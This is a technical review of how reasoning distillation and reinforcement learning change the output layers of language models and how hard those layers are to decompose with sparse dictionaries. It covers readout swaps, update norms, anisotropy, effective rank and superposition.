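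So at least Qwen3.5-9B is very probably a trained reasoner, and its rebuilt output layer preserves 90% of top tokens, about as many as that of Ministral, a base model. This is the strongest evidence against the broad hypothesis that reasoning training in general makes output layers hard to decompose. Long fine-tuning on another model's traces could still have this effect even if Qwen's recipe avoids it, since "post-trained" doesn't specify how much of Qwen's training was distillation and how much was reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-9B's output layer might also have been even easier to rebuild before post-training.

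That last possibility can be tested, because Qwen has also released Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which it describes as "pre-trained only". The label may not be entirely reliable, because the same page gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", as a user pointed out when asking Qwen for clarification. If the base model was trained on some reasoning data, a comparison would understate the effect of the later training.

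### What researchers have compared so far

No published study appears to decompose the output layers of a distilled model and its own base side by side. The existing comparisons of these pairs cover other parts of the model.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each weight matrix inside the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and of the Llama student contributes to four reasoning behaviors, such as backtracking. The estimates for the two models are very different. In the base model, the most important matrix for expressing uncertainty is the last layer's attention output, and the "up" matrix in that layer's feed-forward block isn't among the layer's top three. Zhang and colleagues say that analyzing the base model would have led them to a completely different conclusion about the "up" matrix than analyzing the student did. Both matrices help write the final hidden state, so this is evidence that distillation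 changed what feeds the output layer, but they didn't measure the output layer itself.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers one at a time from the same two models and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Removing certain early or middle layers lowered both models' accuracy by at least 60 percentage points. The student started from a higher score and was slightly more robust to losing a late layer. Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that cover two models at once, on the hidden states of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their bases. They found self-correction features that steer the student but not the base. Analyzing output rows in the same way would need a different kind of crosscoder.

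### Swapping output layers between checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* supplies two tools for such a comparison. The first follows from how a logit changes between two checkpoints. If the hidden state moves by Δh and a token's row by Δw, then

Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

In the earlier toy example, the row for "ticket" is (2, 1.5) and the hidden state is (0.2, 1.4), which gives a logit of 2.5. If training changes the state to (1, 1) and the row to (2.5, 1.5), the logit rises to 4.0. Changing only the state would raise the logit by 1.0, and changing only the row would raise it by 0.1. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both change, because both increased in the first coordinate.

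A readout swap measures these terms by keeping the hidden state fixed and scoring it with another checkpoint's output layer. He et al. did this across Pythia's pretraining. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B's own output layer scores "is" above "are" for the hidden state of "The keys to the cabinet", while the final output layer scores "are" higher for the same state. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, swapping in the output layer from step 1,000 lowers the loss of hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats per token, so the output layer lags behind the hidden states early in training. The effect is much smaller in English, where the best swap, with the layer from step 512, lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats and the layer from step 1,000 makes predictions worse.

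Swapping output layers between checkpoints can also reveal a faulty one. He and colleagues scored hidden states from step 47,000 of Pythia-1B with output layers from later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the layer from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The hidden states were the same each time, so the problem lay in the output layer of the released step-116,000 checkpoint. Comparing students with their bases requires separating the output layer's effect from that of the hidden states in the same way.

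A later output layer may be fitted to hidden states in a rotated coordinate system, in which case a swap mixes the rotation with real changes in the rows. On a test of subject–verb agreement, applying Pythia-1B's final output layer to the hidden states from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. After He and colleagues rotated that layer to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A student starts from its base's weights, so its coordinates have probably moved much less than Pythia's did over most of pretraining. The swap should still be run with and without such an alignment. The gains of the final normalization should also be folded into each output layer before the swap, so that the result doesn't depend on how a model splits its scale between the two.

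### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Because features differ between separately trained dictionaries, matching a base feature to a student feature is unreliable. The second tool, parameter-trajectory crosscoding, avoids the matching. It fits one dictionary to every token's row at every checkpoint t:

rebuilt row of token v at t = Σ_f z_v,f D_f(t) + a bias for checkpoint t

Each token has one strength z_v,f per feature, shared by all checkpoints, while each feature has a separate direction D_f(t) at each checkpoint. A feature is active for a token at a given checkpoint only if z_v,f times the length of D_f(t) exceeds a learned threshold. A feature can therefore appear, grow, rotate or fade during training while keeping the same index. Fitting uses only the weights, which removes WikiText as a possible confound.

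In all three Pythia sizes that He and colleagues analyzed, the output layer reorganizes most between steps 512 and 1,600, in roughly the first 1% of pretraining. The largest change falls in that window for 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia. Around the same time, the rows of Pythia-160M's output layer begin to reflect word meaning. A simple classifier that sorts tokens into 35 WordNet categories, such as animals or foods, can detect all 35 by step 1,000, and its median accuracy rises from chance to 87% by the end of training.

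He and colleagues tested whether the output layer's learning rate sets this timing by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that rate. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, while the final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. An output layer can evidently develop quite differently with little effect on how well the model predicts.

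The method would use two checkpoints instead of 32 if applied to a student and its base. A feature whose direction is short in the base and long in the student may come from distillation, and its tokens would show whether it concerns words like "wait". Such features call for caution, because the choice of checkpoints affects the result. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peak early and then decay, but a dictionary fitted only from step 256 onward finds almost no features of this kind. The crosscoder is best for locating changes in the rows. Measuring top-token agreement would still require a separate dictionary for each output layer, because the shared dictionaries for Pythia preserve only about 70% of top tokens.

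### The missing comparison

The experiment would mainly compare Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama student, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen student. Adding the general Qwen2.5-7B would show the separate effect of the mathematics specialization, and adding Qwen3.5-9B and its base model would test a different kind of reasoning training.

Each output layer should get its own dictionaries, trained from at least three seeds with the same width, budget and number of steps. Some of the dictionaries should be trained without the prism loss and with uniform sampling of rows, so that they depend on the weights alone. The computation is modest. He and colleagues trained a dictionary for Ministral at the larger budget in 12.2 hours on one Nvidia A40, a mid-range data-center chip, so three seeds for each of the four core models would take roughly 150 hours.

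All models should then process the same passages, a mix of ordinary English and reasoning traces. A few traces should come from a source other than R1, because the students have learned to imitate R1's style and their bases have not. For each student and its base, the comparison applies both output layers to both sets of hidden states, and measures top-token agreement between the original layer and its rebuilt version in each of the four combinations. Applying the base layer to the student's states, for instance, shows how well the base's dictionary works on the states that distillation produced.

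To account for near-ties, the comparison should also measure agreement on states with similar margins, or reweight the base's states to match the student's distribution of margins. Like the change in the logit, the change in the reconstruction error h · r splits into three terms, Δh · r + h · Δr + Δh · Δr. This separates the effect of hidden states moving toward old residuals from the effect of residuals growing or changing direction. Because residuals depend on the seed, these terms should be averaged over several dictionaries.

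| Outcome | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The base's agreement is already about 75% | Architecture, tokenizer, pretraining or a poorly suited recipe; distillation is not needed |
| Agreement falls when the student's output layer scores the base's states | Distillation changed the rows |
| Agreement falls when the base's output layer scores the student's states | Distillation changed the hidden states |
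| Agreement falls only when both come from the student | Rows and states changed together, so that the new states point along the new residuals |
| The drop disappears once margins match | More near-ties |
| The drop appears on ordinary English but not on reasoning traces | Evaluation far from the student's usual text |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B is as low as its student, and Qwen2.5-7B is not | Specialization in mathematics, for the Qwen student |
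| Seeds differ as much as base and student do | Chance in dictionary training |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If agreement fell by ten points in Llama and half of the drop remained after matching margins, both near-ties and a real change in the fit would have contributed. The first row of the table is the easiest to check, since it requires only a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B and the existing one for its student.

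## How far distillation and reinforcement learning move the output layer

It is still unclear whether distillation moved the rows of the students' output layers far enough to make those layers harder to decompose. Several studies compared checkpoints before and after reasoning training, and most found that imitating a teacher's traces moves a model's weights much further than RLVR does. But they mainly measured the attention and feed-forward matrices or the whole model. Only one reports a separate figure for the output layer, and that figure is probably wrong.

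### The size of the updates

The Qwen student has the largest update in these studies. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from those of the Qwen student and calculated the average L2 norm, or length, of the difference. They did the same for models trained in four other ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to math problems; on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities for it; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the RLVR method described earlier.

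They also used singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update into directions. For each matrix, they added only the strongest direction to the starting model, scaled up to the length of the whole update, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Training method | Average update norm | Share of norm in the strongest direction | Accuracy recovered with the strongest direction | Accuracy recovered with 90% of directions |
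|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Qwen student) | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| RLVR (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

By these figures, distillation moved the weights about 2,000 times as far as DAPO did, and supervised fine-tuning moved them about 1,000 times as far. Elsewhere in the paper, Cai and colleagues put the gap at only 10 to 100 times, which is still large, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

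The training recipes account for part of the difference. Adam, the standard optimizer for this kind of training, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the gradient's size. The peak learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the Qwen student, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the supervised run and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DAPO. DeepSeek also trained for tens of thousands of steps, and the starting models differed. The table therefore shows the combined effect of typical recipes and can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

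On-policy distillation moved the weights only about a fifteenth as far as distillation on R1's traces, so a model can learn from a teacher without a large update. Cai and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own text keeps it close to its starting point because the model already assigns that text high probability. This may be relevant to Qwen3.5-9B, whose output layer is easy to rebuild despite its reasoning training. If Qwen's post-training relied mostly on text the model wrote itself, it may have moved the output layer much less than DeepSeek's recipe did.

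The recovery figures suggest that one direction per matrix is enough for the gains from RLVR but not for those from distillation. But the 1.5% figure overstates the contrast, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores far higher than that without any update. Scaling a single direction to the length of such a large update evidently damaged the model.

### Input embeddings and output rows

Cai and colleagues also plotted token embeddings before and after training. The embeddings shifted visibly under distillation and supervised fine-tuning, and some tokens moved especially far under distillation. They hardly moved under RLVR. These are apparently input embeddings, because they are described as part of the model's "lower-level representation space". The Qwen student and its base have untied input and output embeddings, so the plot doesn't show the output rows.

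The plot by Cai and colleagues is hard to interpret. They reduced the vectors with PCA and then used t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that close neighbors stay close. A gray line joins the two versions of each token. A long line suggests that the token moved away from its old neighbors, and a short line suggests that its two versions remained similar. But t-SNE stretches some distances and shrinks others, so the length of a line doesn't measure how far the vector moved, and line lengths can't be compared between separate plots.

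The shift in the input embeddings is still indirect evidence about the output rows. A token's input vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text, but its output row gets one at every position. Assuming DeepSeek left the output rows trainable, training that visibly moved the input vectors very probably moved the output rows too.

### How many weights changed

A simpler measure is the share of weights that are exactly the same before and after training. In the public checkpoints that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, a smaller counterpart of the 7B student, 2.8% of the weights were unchanged. When other researchers trained the 7B student further with DAPO, 61.7%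 of its weights stayed the same.

These counts cover whole models, but the lowest ones limit how much of the output layer could have stayed unchanged. Qwen3-8B-Base has about 8.2 billion weights, of which 622 million are in the output layer. A version fine-tuned on math and code kept 0.6% of all weights unchanged, or about 49 million. Even if all of those were in the output layer, at least 92% of that layer's weights must have changed. The same calculation gives a minimum of roughly 80% for the 1.5B student. So supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data changed most of the output layer's weights in both models, although the counts don't show how far they moved. RLVR leaves so many weights unchanged that they could include the whole output layer, so the counts set no minimum there.

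The high shares of unchanged weights after RLVR result partly from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At the RLVR learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. At the Qwen student's peak learning rate, a single step can be enough. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RLVR, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which storing the weights at higher precision removed most of it.

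Rounding is only part of the explanation, because RLVR also tends to change certain weights more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the 1.5B student and used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of weights changed in any two runs overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the rule used. Some earlier work used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which counts a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged but can count a proportionally tiny change to a large weight as a change. Zhu and colleagues instead check whether the two stored bfloat16 values are identical. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) uses a numerical tolerance and reports somewhat higher shares of unchanged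 weights after reinforcement learning, 70% to 95%. That preprint is a weak source, since it gets the names of several algorithms wrong (it expands GRPO as "Gated PPO"), but its comparison with supervised fine-tuning shows a difference in the same direction.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*. They compared Qwen3-14B with two fine-tuned versions and one trained by reinforcement learning, and found that about 98% of the weights had changed in each version, both overall and in the output layer. Zhu and colleagues examined the same reinforcement learning checkpoint and one of the two fine-tuned ones.

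| Study | Models | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balashov | Various | 5–15% | 70–95% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Various | 0.6–18.8% | 36–92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The figures from Bai and colleagues look like a measurement error. Fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times that of reinforcement learning, yet all three versions have nearly the same average size of change (65.5 to 66.5) and the same share of changed normalization weights (55.23%). A checkpoint saved at higher precision could make almost every weight look changed, but it wouldn't make the sizes match. Comparing all three versions with the wrong reference model could produce both effects. If that reference was Qwen's own post-trained Qwen3-14B, most of the measured change in all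 three would be its distance from the base. This is a guess, and rerunning the comparison would settle it.

Bai and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer. They say the maximum shift in that layer was slightly larger after reinforcement learning than in one of the fine-tuned versions, but the maximum shifts they list, 1,556 and 1,541, are for the whole model. For the output layer they list only the share of changed weights, which differs by 0.06 percentage points (97.94% against 97.88%).

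### Which directions changed

A large update could still be harmless if it left the structure of the output layer intact. Singular value decomposition helps check this by splitting the weight matrix itself, not just its update, into directions. Each direction's strength is its singular value, and the full list of these values is the matrix's spectrum. The strongest directions, called principal directions, most affect what the matrix does to a typical input.

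Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely changes the spectrum and hardly rotates the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning changes both much more. Their best-controlled comparison is Qwen3-14B, where the fine-tuned and RLVR models share a base and perform similarly on math. They attribute the difference to RLVR's limits on each update, which steer training toward changes that have little effect on existing behavior.

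They then trained the 1.5B student with RLVR. It averaged 53.8% on four math benchmarks when they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions. It averaged 55.4% when they trained only the other half, and 57.4% when they trained all the weights. The parameter counts for this experiment leave out the output layer.

These findings are compatible with the two other accounts of RLVR's updates. Cai and colleagues attribute the gains to a single direction, the strongest one in the update, which can be nearly at right angles to the principal directions of the original matrix. Balashov reports that RLVR updates have almost full rank, meaning that they extend in nearly every direction. Rank counts a direction however weak it is, so an update can have full rank and still get most of its effect from one direction.

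Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning distorts the spectrum. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the 1.5B student with its base and found that distillation multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor. The factor was larger for the attention output matrices. When they replaced the student's singular values with uniformly scaled copies of the base's, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.9% to 69.5%, under a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

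The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Zhu and colleagues' measure of drift can be the same whether or not the shape of the spectrum changes. They divide the length of the change in the singular values by their original length. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, multiplying all three by 1.05 keeps the shape of the spectrum and gives a drift of 5%. Raising only the 10 to 10.56 also gives a drift of 5%, but it changes the shape.

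Both studies found that fine-tuning rotates the directions. He and Cao found that, in each of the student's matrices, the input and output directions had rotated in nearly the same way. When they undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, the student produced nonsense and scored 0% on all four benchmarks. Reapplying the matching rotation restored most of its accuracy.

Rescaling the whole output layer by one factor could not explain the drop in top-token agreement. It would scale every logit and every error of the sparse dictionary by the same proportion, so the same token would still come first. Rotating both sides of the matrix, however, would generally change the angles between rows, because one side corresponds to tokens. That could make the rows easier or harder to rebuild from shared directions. But He and Cao's main analysis covers only attention and feed-forward matrices,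 and Zhu and colleagues give no separate spectrum for the output layer.

### The last matrices before the output layer

One of the matrices that shape the final hidden state is unusually important in R1-distilled models. The last layer's feed-forward block multiplies its input by two matrices, "gate" and "up". It passes the gate result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it entry by entry with the up result. A third matrix, "down", maps the product back to the size of the hidden state, and the model adds the resulting vector to the hidden state.

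Zhang and colleagues rounded only the last layer's up matrix to 3 bits per weight. The R1-distilled model's average accuracy fell by 16.3%, although this matrix holds less than 1% of the weights in either student. For comparison, rounding weights throughout the Llama student to 3 bits with GPTQ, a common compression method, lowered its average over three benchmarks from 65.2% to 47.8%. Protecting the last layer's feed-forward matrices during compression raised average accuracy by 6.57%.

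This shows that the matrix is important, but not that distillation changed it. An error in the last layer also does more damage than a similar error in an earlier layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. The earlier comparison of the Llama student with its base is better evidence of a change.

### How much the predictions change

RLVR changes the weights little, and it also changes the model's predictions little at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B models trained with RLVR solve problems from AIME 2024. At each position in these solutions, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model. The two were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Supervised fine-tuning of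 the same base model changed the predictions at many more positions.

A few changed tokens account for most of the accuracy gain. Meng and colleagues let the base model write the solutions but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Substituting about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. In the opposite test, substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy back to 8%. For the DAPO model, which scores about 45%, it took about 280 substitutions to match its accuracy and 173 to erase its gain.

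RLVR mostly promotes tokens that were already likely under the base model. At the positions with large changes, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

Cai and colleagues took solutions written by trained models and checked where the base model would have picked a different token. The two models' choices differed substantially more often with distillation and supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For RLVR, the differing tokens were mostly openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "But" and "Wait".

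The output layer can change even when the model's predictions stay the same. Meng and colleagues found that the model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions. At such positions, large changes in the logits can have little effect on the probabilities. For example, if one token leads another by 8 logits, cutting the lead to 7 raises the second token's probability only from 0.03% to 0.09%. Meng and colleagues also dropped unlikely tokens before comparing the two models, which hides such changes completely.

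The word "the" provides some evidence that the changes come from the hidden states. It is among the most frequent tokens at positions where predictions change a lot, but at most positions where it appears, the predictions barely differ. A change to its row in the output layer would affect its logit wherever the hidden state has a component along that change, while a change in the hidden states can be specific to a context. The pattern therefore fits a change in the hidden states better, although a change in the row could also have little visible effect where predictions are confident.

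The positions that RLVR changes may also be hard to explain with a sparse dictionary, even if the output layer hardly changed. Under SimpleRL, they are mostly positions where the base model spread its probability over several tokens. If the top tokens are still nearly tied after training, the dictionary will do worst at the few dozen tokens that can determine whether the answer is right.

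## Anisotropy, effective rank and superposition in the output layer

An update's effect on decomposition depends on how it rearranges the output layer's rows. Researchers describe this arrangement with a few summary measures, but most of these can also change when neither the model's predictions nor a sparse dictionary is affected. A difference in these measures between a model trained to reason and its base model would therefore be easy to misread.

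### Four measures of how rows are arranged

Anisotropy is the tendency of a set of vectors to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly. The simplest measure of it is the mean pairwise cosine, which Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, compute over all pairs of the n rows:

A = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} cos(w_i, w_j)

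It is about 0 if the rows point in unrelated directions and 1 if they all point the same way.

Partition-function isotropy looks at the denominator of the softmax. For a hidden state c of length 1, that denominator is

Z(c) = Σ_v exp(c · w_v)

The isotropy is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, where c runs over the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the principal directions of the output layer W. A value of 1 means that Z(c) is the same in all of these directions.

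Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix really uses, with partial credit for weak ones. If σ_k are the singular values and p_k = σ_k / Σσ is each one's share of their sum, then

R = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

R equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are equal, and is close to 1 when one value dominates. Kulkarni and colleagues divide R by its maximum so that models of different widths can be compared.

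The mean squared overlap is the average of cos²(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of centred rows, x_i = w_i − μ. Random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared overlap of 1/d, which is 0.00028 for the Qwen student's 3,584 dimensions. The minimum possible average for n rows is (n − d) / (d(n − 1)), which is only about 2% below 1/d when n is 152,064, as it is here. Higher values mean that the rows are concentrated along some directions, so this measure is closely related to effective rank and doesn't count features.

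### A common shift changes the measures but not the predictions

If two rows are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

| Measure | Original rows | Centred rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.98 | −1 |
| Partition-function isotropy | 0.00007 | 0.65 |
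| Effective rank (at most 2) | 1.36 | 1 |

Both versions make the same predictions. With the hidden state (0.2, 1.4) from the earlier toy example, both give a margin of 2.8 and assign the first token 94% of the probability. Yet centring makes the rows look far more isotropic by one measure and lowers their effective rank, because two centred rows always lie on a single line.

The same holds for any output layer, because a vector added to every row adds the same amount to every logit. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this to stabilize training by subtracting the mean row after every step. In models of 16 to 221 million parameters with untied weights, the average increase in loss from a badly chosen learning rate fell from 0.31–0.51 nats to 0.03–0.06. Centring helps because computers round logits, and the rounding error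 is smaller when the logits are smaller. For example, if one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token should get 14.2% of the probability, but rounding its logit to 128 cuts this to 9.1%.

Sparse Readout Prism subtracts the mean row before it fits the dictionary, so a rise in anisotropy caused by a shift common to all rows need not make the layer harder to decompose. Only measures computed on centred rows could matter, and even those are loosely related to sparse decomposition. If the centred rows lay mostly along a few hundred directions, a dictionary would have less to learn, and effective rank and mean squared overlap would both show this. But a sparse dictionary works best when small groups of rows share directions, which neither measure detects well.

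Suppose the Qwen student's 152,064 rows formed 50,688 groups of three identical rows, with each group pointing in a random direction. A dictionary with one direction per group could rebuild every row exactly from a single direction. If all the rows were unrelated, a dictionary of that size could rebuild only a third of them this way. The mean squared overlap would differ by just 5% between the two cases.

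Singular values also aren't enough to tell whether an output layer is harder to decompose. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built synthetic data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with an output layer whose largest singular value was 100 times its smallest. They tested whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the known directions better from the logits or from a version without the layer's unequal scaling. With the same singular values, removing the scaling raised the average cosine between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the data were sparse before scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when the data were sparse in the logits. These autoencoders learned from logits and hidden states, so the results apply only by analogy to dictionaries learned from the output layer's rows.

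### Why rows drift in the same direction

As He and colleagues note in their study of pretraining, training pushes the row of every token except the correct one away from the hidden state, so the rows of many tokens drift in shared directions. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so training almost always pushes its row away from the most common hidden states. This was an early explanation for why token vectors seemed to lie in a narrow cone.

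Under plain gradient descent, however, these pushes can't move the mean row, because the weights p_v − y_v in the gradient sum to zero over the vocabulary. The pull on the correct token's row exactly cancels the pushes on all the others.

The Adam optimizer upsets this balance. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradients, based on their second moment (the average of their squares). This enlarges the tiny pushes on rare tokens. In the extreme case, the toy rows for "bug", "ticket" and "door" would each move one step, one toward h and two away from it, so their mean would move a third of a step away from h. In a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, nearly all the rows would move away together. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that identified Adam's second moment as the root cause of the common shift. They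 also cite a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that token vectors are spread nearly evenly around their own center. If so, most of the anisotropy in an output layer is the kind that Sparse Readout Prism removes.

Self-attention itself may also produce anisotropy, according to work cited by Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They caution that some published conclusions depend on fragile metrics. They also tracked token vectors over the later part of pretraining and found that the vectors of frequent tokens stay closer to their average position than those of rare tokens. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the correlation between this distance and log frequency is about −0.5. They measured input vectors, but SmolLM2 models have tied weights, so their input vectors are also their output rows.

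### Effective rank in 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether effective rank can predict how good a model is. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, in the style of OLMo, a family of fully open language models. The models differed in batch size, learning rate, amount of training text and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step.

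Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5. Effective rank also did not reliably predict how well a model learned Python code in later fine-tuning.

Effective rank depended mostly on the training settings. Larger batches raised it, especially in the smaller models, while the loss was lowest at a medium batch size. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Partition-function isotropy stayed near 0.5 for most models and fell mainly when weight decay was low. The rows were not mean-centered in these measurements, so part of the variation may come from the shift they share.

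Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a claim that low effective rank damages small models. Pythia-14M gets worse late in pretraining, just as the effective rank of its output layer drops sharply. They trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model with a small batch and relatively little text. The effective rank of its output layer also became very low, but its loss didn't rise. However, the models with the lowest effective rank lost the most accuracy when compressed to fewer bits per weight.

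They advise comparing these measures only between models with matched training settings, and testing the models' performance as well. Comparing the Llama student's effective rank with Ministral's would therefore be weak evidence about distillation, because the two models had different pretraining. Comparing the student with Llama-3.1-8B would be much better, but the difference could still come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning settings rather than the reasoning traces. In the small models, for example, a learning rate that ended at 10% of its peak, as DeepSeek's did, left a higher effective rank than one that ended near zero. A useful control would be a copy of the base model fine-tuned with DeepSeek's settings on the same amount of ordinary text.

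### Six larger models and the effect of tied weights

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the anisotropy of input embeddings in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. These embeddings also serve as the output layer only in models with tied weights.

| Model | Weights | Length of mean vector | Mean pairwise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 |
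| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | unclear | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | untied | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Shravan highlights GPT-OSS-120B, whose mean vector is about 60 times as long as that of Llama-3.2-1B, and suggests tied weights as one cause, without showing that the model has them. But the length of the mean vector depends on the scale of the whole table. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared length of their mean is almost exactly the mean pairwise cosine. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B is unremarkable. A shared direction accounts for only 5% of its scaled vectors' squared length, compared with 45% in SmolLM2-135M.

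The three models with tied weights have the highest cosines, but they are also the three smallest, so the table can't separate the effect of tying from that of size. Tying could plausibly raise the cosines, though. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compares a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. After a linear map aligns the matrices, the tied matrix has an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output layer and 0.53 with its input embeddings. The tied matrix is closer to the output layer because gradients from the output side dominate early in training, and making the input gradients larger reduces this bias. A tied matrix is therefore mostly an output layer and drifts as output layers do.

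Input embeddings in an untied model change much less than the output layer. By step 20,000, the input embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output layer. The low cosines of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base may therefore be low because input embeddings change so little, and the output layers of these models could be considerably more anisotropic.

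### How much superposition output layers have

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured row overlaps in the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treat each token as a feature. Because no row has a length near zero and there are far more rows than dimensions, they conclude that all these layers are in strong superposition, meaning that the layers represent every feature but with some overlap. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, as expected if the rows are spread out in a way that limits interference. Liu and colleagues describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to it.

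A layer this crowded can work because softmax suppresses small overlaps. Suppose a hidden state points exactly along one token's row and gives that token a logit of 20. In 3,584 dimensions, an unrelated row of the same length typically produces a logit of about ±0.33. Even 152,063 such tokens would together get about 0.03% of the probability.

However, any output layer with many more tokens than dimensions and no near-zero rows would pass this test of superposition, so the test can't distinguish a reasoning model from its base. Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps without centring the rows, so a shift shared by all rows can inflate them. A mean cosine of 0.05 alone adds at least 0.0025 to the mean squared overlap, nine times the 0.00028 expected of random directions in 3,584 dimensions. Differences in this shared shift may account for some of the noise.

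Treating each token as a feature also conflicts with the idea behind a sparse dictionary, in which each row combines many features and tokens share them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that fits this idea better. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder of a stated type can still read each of them with a stated accuracy. The degree of superposition is the number of features the decoder can read per dimension, so it depends on the decoder. For example, if two rarely active features share one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU can read both almost perfectly, but a linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

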